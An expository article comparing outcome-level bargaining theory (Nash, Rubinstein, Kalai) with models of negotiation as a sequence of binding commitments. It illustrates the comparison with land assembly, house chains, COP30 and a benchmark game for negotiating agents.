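# Multi-party negotiation as a sequence of binding commitments

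## Two ways to describe a negotiation

Negotiation is the process by which parties who could all gain from cooperating settle the terms. A multi-party negotiation has three or more parties, such as a developer and several landowners, or the states at a climate conference. Economists and computer scientists have mostly described it as a search for one final result. The parties trade offers, no offer binds anyone, and at the end they either accept a complete deal or leave without one. This is called outcome-level bargaining.

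In many other negotiations, two of the parties sign a deal that commits one of them to an action, and everyone then bargains in a changed situation. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, report that professional frontline negotiators often build agreements this way, from deals between two parties or a small group. Each such promise is an action-level commitment, which binds a party to one concrete action before the overall result is settled. In the formal model they propose, each party has a list of actions it could promise. A party can make a promise at any turn but can never withdraw it, and nobody receives a payoff until the last turn. Strategy then includes deciding whom to approach first and which promise to secure early.

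### What the parties stand to gain

A party is a person, firm, state or program that negotiates on its own behalf, so an estate agent who only carries offers between a buyer and a seller is not a party. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house sale between two parties. Aruna will sell her house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have £20,000 of gain to divide. If they are equally impatient, Muthoo expects them to split the gain equally and trade at £60,000.

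The disagreement point is what each of them gets if the talks fail. Muthoo varies the case to show why it matters. In this version, a rising market may end the talks, and Aruna would then sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000, while Mohan would find another house that leaves him £7,000 ahead. Only £10,000 of the original £20,000 now depends on their reaching a deal. The price must be between £53,000 and £63,000, and an equal split of the £10,000 puts it at £58,000. Mohan pays £2,000 less than in the original case because his fallback is better than Aruna's.

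Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave a theoretical basis for the equal split. He set each side's result without cooperation at zero and looked for a deal that meets three conditions. No other deal may be better for both sides, bargainers in symmetrical positions must gain equally, and removing options they would not have chosen anyway must not change the result. The only deal that meets all three is the one that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. When the parties are dividing a sum of money, this product is largest at an even split.

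A result is efficient if no other feasible result would make some party better off and none worse off. If the parties can pay each other, an efficient result is one with the largest total gain. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only barter. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By the values Nash assigns, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball, even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he can compensate Jack only with goods. If they could also use money, counted on the same scale, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack 5. The total gain would rise from 17 to 18, and each would gain 9.

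That 5 is a side payment, a transfer that one party makes to win another's consent. People do not always have one available, or do not think of it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines two neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth 8 hours a week of their time. Running it takes 10 hours, and one person must do the whole job. The troop is worth 16 hours to the pair, yet Schelling thought it far from certain that one neighbour would run it in return for cash or 5 hours of gardening.

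He was more hopeful about a drainage ditch that costs $1,000 and is worth $800 to each of two homeowners, who will probably agree to share the bill. But if the ditch empties onto a third neighbour's lawn, the damage there is an externality, an effect of a deal on someone who did not sign it. Nash's theory assumes there are no externalities, so nothing one bargainer does without the other's consent can affect the other. This is a mild idealisation for two people haggling over toys but a strong one for three parties, since any two of them may be able to make a deal at the expense of the third.

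### Offers, binding steps and packages

House sales in England also show how an offer differs from a commitment. After a seller accepts an offer, either side can withdraw until they exchange signed contracts. Legal Choices' *Exchange of contract* defines the exchange as the point when the contract becomes binding on both. The UK government's *Home buying and selling reform roadmap* (2026) puts the average time from accepted offer to completion at around 120 days, and about one sale in three falls through.

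Exchanging contracts creates a binding commitment, which is a promise to act that its maker cannot withdraw alone. The buyer and seller can still cancel the contract together, and a deal that its signatories can reopen works differently from one that they can't. Some commitments are also more binding than others. For example, the UK government plans to require earlier contracts under which withdrawing without a legitimate reason would incur a penalty.

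A penalty can be enough to make a commitment binding. Schelling describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to the buyer, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling points out that the seller can get around this by offering the outsider a modest sum to call off the bet.

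A family that must sell its flat to buy a house is in the middle of a chain of sales, and wants to avoid ending up with two homes or none. According to QLaw's *Property Chains FAQs*, a law firm's guide, all the linked sales exchange contracts on the same day, and the chain is safe only once everyone has exchanged. This resembles a package agreement, which covers all issues and parties and takes effect only as a whole. Trade negotiators have used package agreements on a larger scale. The WTO's *The Doha Round in brief* calls this the "single undertaking" and gives the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed".

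When parties negotiate a package to be agreed at the end, each is as free halfway through the talks as someone who has only made an offer. It commits to every term at once on the last day. A party that takes a binding step, however, commits to one term while the rest are still open.

Even between two parties, negotiating two matters together rather than separately can change what each gets. Schelling wrote that this choice is "by no means neutral to the outcome" and gave an example with two projects. Each costs 3 and is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, one party has to carry out each, and side payments are impossible. If they negotiate the projects separately, A will never do either, so B does both. A gains 4 and B gains 2. If B can link the projects and credibly threaten to drop both unless A takes one on, A will do it, because gaining 4 at a cost of 3 is better than getting nothing. A then gains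 1 and B gains 5, so the total is still 6.

Bargaining theorists have formalised both procedures. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) analyses a sequential procedure in which the players sort the issues into groups, settle one group at a time and take their shares of each group as soon as they settle it. Players who follow their best strategies settle one group per period, so four groups take four periods, while a package deal over all the issues would take one.

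### What an unfinished negotiation is worth

Partway through a negotiation, a party can judge its position by its continuation value, which is what it expects to end up with, given the commitments already made and the play still to come. The family that has contracted to sell its flat but has not yet found a house is due a known sum of money, but how well placed it is depends on the house it can expect to buy with that money. Benac and colleagues build their model around continuation value. They consider its value for each party under any set of existing commitments, and a party judges a proposed deal by how much the deal raises its own continuation value.

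A continuation value can be worked out by backward reasoning, which means solving the last decision first and then using the answer to solve the one before it. For example, someone deciding what to pay for a cheap printer does well to find out first what the ink will cost, because after the purchase there may be only one brand that fits. Game theorists call a set of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each party's plan is best for it at every point the game could reach. Backward reasoning is the usual way to find one in a game with a known last move.

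### Two plots of land

A developer needs two plots that belong to different owners. Together the plots are worth 100 to the developer, but either plot alone is worth nothing to anyone, including its owner. All three parties know this, and the participants in any deal split the gain from it equally.

Suppose first that all three parties negotiate together and sign one agreement. If anyone refuses, everyone gets zero. If all agree, they divide 100, and since they are in the same position, each gets 33.3.

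If the developer instead buys for cash, first from one owner and then from the other, and both sales are final, the negotiation is a special case of the model in Miceli and Segerson (2011), *Sequential Bargaining, Land Assembly, and the Holdout Problem*, which they solve by working backwards.

The analysis starts with the second purchase, when the developer already owns the first plot. If talks with the second owner fail, that plot is worthless. If they succeed at a price of p, the developer pays p and has land worth 100. A deal therefore improves the developer's position by 100 − p and the second owner's by p. An equal split requires 100 − p = p, so the price is 50. The first payment does not affect this price, because the developer has lost that money with or without the second deal.

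At the first purchase, both sides can foresee that the second plot will cost 50. Securing the first plot therefore gives the developer the chance to pay 50 for something worth 100, a continuation value of 50 before it pays the first owner. Without a deal both get zero, so they split the 50 equally and the first owner receives 25. The developer ends up with 100 − 50 − 25 = 25.

| | First owner | Second owner | Developer | Total |
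|---|---|---|---|---|
| One three-way agreement | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Two cash purchases | 25 | 50 | 25 | 100 |

The land, the parties and the total are the same in both rows, but the developer's disagreement point differs. In the three-way talks it is zero. When the developer meets the second owner it is −25, because the developer has already paid out 25. The developer finishes with 25, so it gains 50 from the second deal, the same amount as the second owner. With more plots, the shares become more unequal. The last owner always takes half, the one before a quarter and the one before that an eighth, while the developer keeps only as much as the first owner. The division changes again if the developer pays only if it obtains both plots. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment with conditional contracts that add a bonus.

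The total stays at 100 only because the owners lose nothing by selling. If each of them instead values their own plot at 40, the project is still worth doing, since it turns land worth 80 into land worth 100. But with the developer already committed, the second owner gets 70, the midpoint between 40 and 100. That leaves the developer at most 30 to spend on the first plot, whose owner will not take less than 40. The developer foresees this and never starts. Miceli and Segerson take this to be the core of the holdout problem, the difficulty of buying up separately owned pieces that are worth most together. In their account, the problem arises without secrecy or stubbornness.

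Real bargainers may not reason this way. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem* (Swope, Wielgus and colleagues, 2011), people played a land-assembly game for money with one buyer and two sellers. When the contracts were unconditional and one seller earned more than the other, the first seller was the one who earned more. Most sellers who bargained in sequence also preferred to go first. The 25 and 50 follow if everyone looks ahead correctly and expects the others to do the same, and they are a poor forecast of what two particular landowners will get.

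There are three views on how to treat binding steps. The first is that a model of a negotiation needs only the final agreement. The second is that it needs every binding step, because the steps can change the parties' shares or stop a good project. The third, which is as much advice to negotiators as a theory, is that nobody should be bound until the parties have agreed on everything. Supporters of these views disagree about whether the order of deals changes who gains, what happens to those a deal leaves out, and how much it matters that signatories can reopen what they signed. They also disagree about whether small commitments build the cooperation that larger ones need, and whether a chain of deals, each acceptable to those who sign it, can reach the best overall result. Programs that negotiate also raise the practical questions of how to value an unfinished set of commitments and whether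 the power to bind themselves leaves them better off.

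## The case for modelling only the final agreement

An offer that nobody has accepted changes neither the results open to the parties nor their fallbacks, so someone who knows those two things can leave the offers out of the model. As Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, theorists who work this way treat any two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point as one problem, however different the two are physically. Critics have objected to this.

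Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, defends leaving the bargaining process out of the model. A theory that uses only payoffs doesn't explain how people reach a deal, but its conclusions don't depend on unimportant details of procedure. Negotiators phone each other, bluff and adjourn, and anyone who models every move needs a new model when the next meeting runs differently.

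### Nash's solution in full

Nash's problem consists of S, the set of all payoff combinations the parties could reach together, and d, the disagreement point. He assumed that the bargainers are highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes, and that they can choose between deals at random, for example by tossing a coin.

To Nash's three conditions (efficiency, symmetry and indifference to unchosen options), Kıbrıs's modern version adds a fourth, which Nash built into his way of measuring payoffs: the deal must stay the same if someone doubles the numbers that represent one party's payoffs. Only Nash's product rule satisfies all four. For any number of parties, it picks, among the results that leave nobody worse off than d, the one with the largest value of

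(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂) × … × (xₙ − dₙ),

where xᵢ is what party i gets from the deal and n is the number of parties.

Suppose two firms are planning a pilot project that will give the first firm x and the second firm y. They can choose any x and y with x + 2y ≤ 8, so at the limit each extra unit for the second firm means two fewer for the first. Without a deal, both get zero. At the limit x = 8 − 2y, so the product xy is (8 − 2y)y, which is largest at y = 2, and the firms agree on (4, 2).

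The axioms lead to the same answer without the formula. If we measure the first firm's payoff as u units of 4 and the second's as v units of 2, the limit becomes 4u + 4v ≤ 8, or u + v ≤ 2. The firms are now in symmetrical positions, so they must gain equally, and the efficient equal split is u = v = 1, which is (4, 2) in the old units. Nash uses the same change of units in his general proof. When the limit is a curve, he encloses the set of possible payoffs in a larger symmetrical set that touches it at the point with the largest product, solves the larger problem, and then removes the extra options.

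Kıbrıs applies the rule to a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides must agree on the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the country will charge on EU goods in the meantime. If the country's payoff is t and the EU's is 1 − t, Nash's rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country dislikes risk, so that its payoff is √t, the product of the payoffs, (1 − t)√t, is largest at t = 1/3, so the more cautious side gets the worse deal. The calculation doesn't depend on who spoke first or how many drafts the two delegations exchanged.

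### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Nash's axioms describe a result that reasonable bargainers might accept, but they leave open whether self-interested people who trade offers would reach it. The standard answer is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which *Binding Agreements I* (Ray 2006) sets out in full. Two parties divide a cake of size 1. One proposes a division and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal, they swap roles and try again in the next round. A share received next round is worth only d times as much as the same share now, where d is between 0 and 1.

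If the parties can make any threat they like, any split can be an equilibrium. Both could insist on 90:10 for ever, and neither would do better by changing its own plan alone. But some of these threats are not credible. With d = 0.9, a party that expects half the cake next round values that at 0.45 today, so it should accept 0.46 now, whatever it has threatened. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats, leaving only one split.

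Call the proposer's share P. A responder who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets P one round later, which is worth dP today. The proposer therefore offers exactly dP and keeps the rest:

P = 1 − dP, so P = 1/(1 + d), and the responder gets d/(1 + d).

With d = 0.9 the proposer gets 0.526 and the responder 0.474. The responder accepts the first offer, because 0.9 × 0.526 = 0.474.

That calculation assumes that every proposer gets the same share. Ray's proof drops the assumption and instead limits what a proposer could get in any equilibrium. No proposer can get more than 1, so refusing is worth at most 0.9 to the responder, and a proposer who offers slightly more than 0.9 is sure of keeping about 0.1. But if every proposer is sure of 0.1, a responder can secure 0.09 in today's terms by waiting, so no proposer can get more than 0.91. Refusing is then worth at most 0.819, which raises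 the proposer's minimum to 0.181. Repeating these steps makes the upper and lower limits converge at 0.526.

The proposer's small advantage shrinks as d approaches 1, and in the limit the parties split the cake equally. Unequal patience has a lasting effect. If the proposer's d is 0.9 and the responder's is 0.8, Ray's general formula gives the proposer 0.714. Kıbrıs reports a broader 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that the equilibrium of this game approaches Nash's solution as the parties become more patient.

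The best evidence for the outcome-level view is probably that a model with explicit moves and a set of axioms that mention no moves lead to the same deal. But the two approaches share an important assumption. As *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out, payoffs in both depend only on the agreement, not on the history of play.

### Three parties and too many answers

With three or more parties, a bargaining model needs a rule for who proposes after a refusal. Ray compares two such rules for dividing the cake when everyone must agree. If the first party to refuse makes the next offer, the proposer gets 1/(1 + (n − 1)d) and each of the others gets d/(1 + (n − 1)d). For three parties and d = 0.9, that is 0.357 for the proposer and 0.321 for each of the others. If the proposer is chosen at random each round, the proposer gets 0.4 and each of the others gets 0.3. Under both rules,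 the shares approach equal thirds as the parties become more patient, which again suggests that procedural details matter little.

These figures hold only if the parties' responses to a given proposal don't depend on what happened before. Without that restriction, almost any outcome is possible, by an argument that Ray credits to Herrero and Shaked and that Herrero set out in 1985.

Suppose that A, B and C all expect A to claim the whole cake and the other two to accept nothing. B could refuse and then propose a fairer division, but that proposal must leave A or C with no more than half. That party will refuse it, because everyone now expects the party who refuses to get the whole cake by claiming it in the next round, which is worth 0.9 today. B ends up with nothing, so B may as well accept nothing at the start. The same kind of threat can sustain any other split, and even a wasteful delay.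 It works whenever d is greater than 1/(n − 1), which is 0.5 for three parties. For two parties d would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible.

A theorist who models only the final agreement cannot predict what three patient parties will agree to, unless they also assume that the parties ignore the past. *Multilateral Bargaining* (Krishna and Serrano, 1996) instead changes the procedure so that a party satisfied with its share can accept it and leave while the others bargain over what remains.

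Suppose A offers B and C 0.321 each. If B accepts and leaves while C refuses, 0.679 of the cake remains, and C makes the next offer to A. C can expect 0.526 of the remainder, or 0.357, which is worth 0.321 today, so C gains nothing by refusing. C also can't win the whole cake by holding out, because B has already left with a slice. The game has a single equilibrium, in which the shares are again 0.357, 0.321 and 0.321.

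This repairs the prediction but weakens the view it supports, because B's departure is a binding deal made before the whole result is settled, and outcome-level bargaining does not allow for such deals. Krishna and Serrano's result supports a weaker claim, that a modeller can sometimes include the binding steps and find that they make no difference to the shares. Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, found the same for a chain of two-party sessions. One party leaves each session with an agreed share, and the other goes on to the next. The chain has a single equilibrium, and its shares approach those of Nash's solution.

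The sequence did matter for the developer with two plots to buy, because the developer had already paid the first owner 25 when the second talks began. In Suh and Wen's sessions, the first share comes out of the cake, so those still bargaining have less to divide. If the first owner's price likewise came out of the project's 100 on completion, a price of 33.3 would leave 66.7 for the developer and the second owner to split equally, so all three would get the same.

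Even with partial agreements, a negotiation can have several equilibrium outcomes if each responder learns only its own share, as Baliga and Serrano (2001) found in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*.

### The Coase argument

A more general argument for ignoring the path goes back to the economist Ronald Coase's 1960 work. Suppose three firms have signed deals that will leave them with 30, 30 and 20, but the best available plan would bring in 100 in total. They can switch to that plan, give each firm what it would have had anyway, and divide the 20 left over. All three gain, so they have no reason to stop at 80. The same is true of any other total below 100. Whatever the parties sign along the way, they will end at 100 if they know their options, can keep talking and can pay each other.

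Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, call it "very much part of the economics folklore" that full information and unrestricted contracting inevitably lead to efficiency. In their framework, the claim holds for two parties, even when each can harm the other, but can fail for three or more.

A defender of the outcome-level view would say that the holdout problem, which kept the developer from starting when each owner valued their plot at 40, arises because the parties are using the wrong contract. If all three sign one agreement and share the gain of 20 equally, each owner gets 46.7, the developer keeps 6.7, and the project goes ahead. On this view, a model in which the developer walks away omits an option that sensible people would find.

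Someone must be able to enforce that contract. Serrano quotes Nash, who admitted in a 1953 paper that the theory needs "a sort of umpire" to hold the players to their commitments. The parties must also find the better plan and agree to it before delay uses up the gain.

Even if all this holds, the argument covers only the total, not each firm's share. If the three firms divide the extra 20 equally, they finish with 36.7, 36.7 and 26.7. If their earlier deals had left them with 20, 30 and 30, the first firm would have finished with 26.7 instead. Someone representing the first firm therefore can't ignore the earlier deals, although someone who only wants to know whether the project will go ahead can.

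### Kalai's step-by-step test

In 1977, Ehud Kalai proposed the step-by-step property, which separates division rules under which earlier deals affect the shares from those under which they don't. Rachmilevitch (2012) states it formally in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions*. The parties first reach an agreement within a small set of options. That agreement becomes their disagreement point when they later bargain over a larger set that includes the small one. A division rule has the property if this process always gives the same result as bargaining over the larger set from the start.

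The two firms can first settle the pilot project, where x + 2y ≤ 8, and then the full project, where x + y ≤ 10. Every result of the pilot is also possible in the full project.

Under Nash's rule, a single negotiation over the full project maximizes xy with x + y = 10 and gives (5, 5). If the firms instead negotiate in two steps, they first agree on (4, 2) for the pilot. Those payoffs add up to 6, so the full project adds 4. Nash's rule now maximizes (x − 4)(y − 2), which splits the 4 equally and gives (6, 4).

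Now suppose the firms always gain equally. In the pilot x = y, so 3x = 8 and each firm gets 2.67, for a total of 5.33. The full project adds 4.67, and splitting that equally brings the firms to (5, 5), the same outcome they would reach in one step.

| Rule | After the pilot | After the full project | Full project at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's product | (4, 2) | (6, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Equal gains | (2.67, 2.67) | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
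| Gains always 2:1 | (4, 2) | (6.67, 3.33) | (6.67, 3.33) |

Nash's rule fails the test. A modeller who applies it to the full project alone will predict (5, 5), which is wrong if the firms have already bound themselves to a pilot deal. The first firm does better with the pilot deal and the second does worse, even though both are fully informed, both take part in every step, and the total is 10 either way. Only proportional rules, under which the parties always gain in a fixed ratio, pass the test. If the parties bargain by such a rule, a modeller needs only the final set of options.

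Proportional rules also have a drawback, because they require a common scale for comparing the parties' gains. In Kıbrıs's tariff example, doubling the numbers for the EU's payoff moves the equal-gains tariff from 1/2 to 2/3, although nobody's preferences have changed. Under Nash's rule, the tariff stays at 1/2.

Money can supply the common scale, and it also removes the disagreement between the rules. If the firms can make side payments during the pilot, they will choose the version that gives the first firm 8 and the second nothing, and the first will pay the second 4. From (4, 4) the full project adds 2, so Nash's rule now also ends at (5, 5). In *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, Hu and Rocheteau (2020) study a buyer with a limited capacity to pay, and derive both Nash's solution and Kalai's from a single game with several rounds. The outcome-level view is therefore well supported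 when every party takes part in every step and they can pay each other freely throughout.

An interim contract may be hard to get even if it would protect everyone. Rachmilevitch considers parties who don't yet know whether a larger set of options will become available, and who risk a breakdown while they wait. An interim contract would insure them, but some may refuse to sign if it also changes the final shares.

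In the pilot example, suppose the talks collapse between the two steps with probability q. If the second firm signs the pilot deal, it gets 4 when the talks survive and 2 when they collapse, or 4 − 2q on average. If it waits, it gets 5 when they survive and nothing when they collapse, or 5 − 5q on average. It will sign only if q is more than one third. Under the equal-gains rule, it would sign whatever the value of q.

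Kalai's property is demanding because it must hold whatever the parties settle first. *Bargaining with an Agenda* (O'Neill, Samet and colleagues, 2001) drops that requirement and models the steps themselves. It treats the agreement at each stage as final for the issues raised so far and as the disagreement point for the next stage. The result depends on the order of the agenda, but not on the precise timing of each stage.

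### Tests of negotiating programs

Looking only at final agreements is practical for researchers who test negotiating programs because a complete deal is easy to score. If each party has points for every option on every issue, its score for a deal is the sum of its points for the chosen options, and a computer can list all possible deals and find the best ones. To score a half-finished set of commitments, researchers would first have to decide what it is likely to lead to.

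The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) has modelled only the final agreement for most of its history, although its 2025 league linked several deals. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) describes the competition's usual protocol for more than two parties, called stacked alternating offers. Programs take turns either accepting the latest offer or making a new one that covers every issue. A deal takes effect only when all have accepted it, and a program that reaches no deal gets a fixed fallback score. ANAC ran three-party contests under these rules from 2015 to 2018 and ranked programs by their average score. Other common measures include an agreement's distance from Nash's solution.

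MiCRO, a very simple strategy, does well under this protocol. It ranks all possible offers from best to worst for itself, starts with the best, and moves down to the next only when every opponent has proposed or accepted at least as many different offers as MiCRO has. It doesn't try to learn what the others want, yet Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues found that it outperformed the competition winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. The designers of the original two-party version had already concluded from similar results that the competition's test problems might be too simple.

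Deal or No Deal, a test that Mike Lewis and colleagues published in 2017, applied the same form to programs that negotiate in English. Two programs exchange non-binding messages about how to divide some books, hats and balls, and then each enters its own record of the agreed division. If the entries don't match, both score zero.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, extended the approach to six language-model agents, using games based on an exercise for teaching negotiation. One agent proposes a project such as an airport, another controls the budget, and the rest include beneficiaries and opponents. They must settle five issues, which allow 720 possible deals, and about 55 of these are acceptable to enough parties. Each agent knows only its own scores and the minimum it should accept. After 24 rounds of discussion, the project's proposer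 names a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimum of at least five parties, including the proposer and the budget holder. The researchers chose these games partly because they can measure success exactly and make a game harder by changing the scores.

Their results also show that earlier proposals count for little in such a test. With the best instructions they tried, GPT-4 agents reached a passing final deal in 81% of games, but in every game the proposer had suggested a passing deal at least once. In about a fifth of games, the agents therefore had an acceptable deal proposed but failed to end with one. A rule that let them lock in terms during the negotiation might have saved some of those deals, or it might have tied them to bad ones. The test can't show which.

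Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, changed the rule for ending the talks and had the same five language-model agents play 20 different games in a row. The agents vote on complete deals, and the first proposal with four votes takes effect. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail. After each game, the agents update private scores for how much they trust one another.

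The agents usually identified the saboteur within a few games, but the trust scores alone did not significantly raise the rate of agreement. In one set of games, agents running on the model Grok-4.1-Fast agreed 45.5% of the time without trust scores and up to 68.5% with scores and instructions for using them. With the same instructions but every score fixed at 0.5, they agreed 49% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the information in the scores about the other parties. Past dealings therefore affected the outcome by changing whose proposals the agents would accept, even though every game started with no commitments in force.

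## The case for modelling every binding step

Muenster and Reisinger (2026) note that negotiation consultants rank the order of talks among the most important choices a negotiator makes. If the consultants are right, a model that contains only the final agreement leaves out a choice that changes the result, and it should instead include each binding step as it happens. Supporters of this view can also point to a formal game in which nobody can ever take back a promise.

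### Whom to approach first

In 1996, James Sebenius, a professor at Harvard Business School, published a set of cases in which someone leading a negotiation had to decide whether to begin with the "harder" or the "easier" parties. Muenster and Reisinger mention land purchases and political endorsements among these cases. Sebenius was interested in how an early supporter changes the choices of those who come later.

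Some people defer to others. If C usually follows B's judgement, it pays to win B over before anyone speaks to C.

An early supporter can also make it worse to be left out. Suppose an organiser wants two towns to join a shared bus network, and joining is worth 8 to each. Staying out is worth 7 to the small town in any case. To the large town it is worth 10 while the small town is also outside, but only 6 once the small town has joined and the traffic goes there instead. If the organiser asks the large town first, and it looks only at how things stand, it refuses. If the organiser signs up the small town first, the large town joins too, and ends up with 8 where it once had 10. (A large town that looked further ahead would foresee that its neighbour was going to join anyway, and would sign even if the organiser asked it first.)

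Sebenius also discusses tactics that depend on what people know and expect, such as keeping early conversations private or creating the impression that a coalition is bound to succeed. *How to Avoid Intercultural Barriers* (Harvard Program on Negotiation, 2009) summarises his advice to plan backwards from the coalition that could sustain the final deal, much as a project manager works back from a completion date. Game theory uses the same backward reasoning, but with more precise numbers.

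Only some of these tactics need binding steps. The organiser's plan for the buses works only if the small town can't easily leave again. But an endorsement from a respected figure can sway others even if she can withdraw it, and a rumour about who is winning can sway them too. Sebenius's cases are good evidence that the path of a negotiation matters, but weaker evidence that binding commitments are the reason.

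### Negotiators in conflict zones

Benac and colleagues, who devised the formal game, drew mostly on the experience of frontline humanitarian negotiators, who bargain with armed groups and local authorities for access to people in need of aid. Their main published source is *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do* (Ma, Mei and colleagues, 2024), for which the researchers interviewed 14 negotiators for 45 to 60 minutes each. They then watched 18 others prepare for a case, once with ChatGPT and once with a planning tool built for the study.

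Several details fit a step-by-step picture of negotiation. The field manual behind the study recommends sorting the issues beforehand, opening with terms that require little of either side to help build the relationship, and leaving the central disputes for later. Ma and colleagues also warn that one concession raises the risk of further ones. Their planning tool lists the short-term and long-term risks of each possible concession, including its effects on the counterpart's leverage and on other organisations, under headings taken from the working practice of a negotiator they interviewed. Judging a concession this way means considering its effect on later talks, which is close to estimating its continuation value.

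Ma and colleagues studied what help negotiators want from AI, and their participants had answered an invitation on a professional mailing list. An earlier study on the same subject, *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), draws on 13 interviews. Neither study counts how many negotiations advance through small binding deals. Benac and colleagues add their own interviews and report that agreements "often" grow this way, but this is the impression of experienced people, and nobody has measured how often it happens.

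### Small groups at a climate conference

The other inspiration for the game was COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025 in Belém, Brazil. Before it began, countries proposed eight additional agenda items, and a fight over the agenda could have delayed the start. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025*, the Brazilian Presidency, which chaired the talks, avoided this by offering separate consultations. It held meetings on the four most contentious items on seven days between 10 and 17 November. The conference's main text, the "Mutirão" decision, came out of these meetings and is named after a Brazilian word for collective effort.

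From there the talks spread into smaller groups. Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025) describes how the Presidency put pairs of ministers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, in charge of the main topics for the second week. The UK and Kenya, for example, led on finance. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spent the second Wednesday in bilateral meetings with delegations from different negotiating groups. On the last night, delegates split into four "huddles", including ones on trade, fossil fuels and adaptation finance (money to help poorer countries cope with a changing climate).

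Progress in one group could depend on progress in another. On the final Friday, the EU offered to go further than it was comfortable with on adaptation finance if the conference produced results on cutting emissions. Someone who modelled only the closing text would miss why it mattered which group reached a result first.

These are observers' and reporters' accounts of a single conference, and much of the bargaining happened behind closed doors. They show that small groups did a large part of the work, but not whether those groups bound anyone.

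### A table of promises

Benac and colleagues modelled this as a game with few rules. A table has one entry for every action that a party could promise, and every entry starts at 0. When party n promises action j, the entry Cₙⱼ changes to 1 and can never change back.

The parties care about goals, and each goal needs a particular set of promises, often from several parties. Goals come in two types. A linear goal counts in proportion to how many of its promises the parties have made, so two promises out of three achieve two thirds of it. An all-or-nothing goal counts only when every promise is in place. If S_g is the share of goal g that the parties have achieved, between 0 and 1, and G_gn is what the whole goal is worth to party n, then party n's payoff at the end of the game is

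the sum over all goals of G_gn × S_g.

The values can be negative, which is how the game represents costs and harms.

In an invented example, an aid agency, a village and a local authority could together reopen a clinic. This would require the agency to send staff, the village to repair the building, and the authority to let supplies through. The authority also wants the village to hand over a warehouse.

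| Goal | Promises it needs | Agency | Village | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic reopens | Staff, repair and passage | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Repair work | Repair | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Warehouse changes hands | Warehouse | 0 | −25 | 10 |

The clinic is an all-or-nothing goal. With staff and repair promised but no passage for supplies, it is worth nothing to anyone, and the village has a payoff of −10 because of the repair. If the clinic were a linear goal, the same two promises would be worth 20 to each party, and the village's payoff would be +10. All-or-nothing goals are harder to negotiate because the parties who move early may gain nothing until the last promise is made.

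Parties can pay each other only if a payment is among the listed actions. Modelling only the final agreement works best under conditions that include free side payments, so this game does not meet them.

### One turn of the game

The parties propose in a fixed rotation, so each gets the same number of turns. In the version Benac and colleagues tested, every party knows what each goal is worth to all of them and can see the whole table.

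The proposer chooses one partner, then looks for the offer that is best for itself among those the partner would accept. An offer can contain new promises by both parties, with a fixed limit on the number each can make. The limit is there because practitioners told the researchers that a single meeting usually produces only a few agreements. If the partner accepts, the promised entries switch to 1 permanently. If it rejects the offer, the table stays as it was and the next party proposes.

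Call the current table C, the promises in the offer Δ, and the table with those promises added C ⊕ Δ. If V_m is the continuation value of partner m, it accepts when

V_m(C ⊕ Δ) ≥ V_m(C).

The partner accepts if it expects to finish the game at least as well off with the deal as without it. This condition compares two forecasts of the final payoff and does not include today's payoff. Because the offer is take-it-or-leave-it, the proposer has no reason to leave the partner more than the condition requires. In small games, a computer can find V exactly by working backwards from the last turn, but larger games need estimates.

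The clinic example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose nobody has promised anything and two turns are left: the agency proposes now, and the authority proposes last.

The agency could offer the village staff in return for the repair. The authority would then hold the one missing promise, and on the last turn it could offer the village passage for supplies in exchange for the warehouse. The village would accept the authority's offer and finish with 30 − 10 − 25 = −5, because if it refused, it would still owe the repair, get no clinic and finish with −10. Looking ahead from the first turn, the village would therefore refuse the agency's offer, since accepting leads to −5 and refusing leads to 0, because with one turn left no two parties can reopen the clinic by themselves.

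The agency does better by leaving the repair until last. It can exchange staff for passage with the authority, or go to the village and promise staff without asking for anything yet. Either way, the authority needs the village's repair on the last turn. If the authority also asked for the warehouse, the village would refuse, because it has promised nothing yet and would get −5 by agreeing and 0 by refusing. The authority therefore asks for the repair alone, and the clinic reopens. The agency gets 30, the village 20 and the authority 30.

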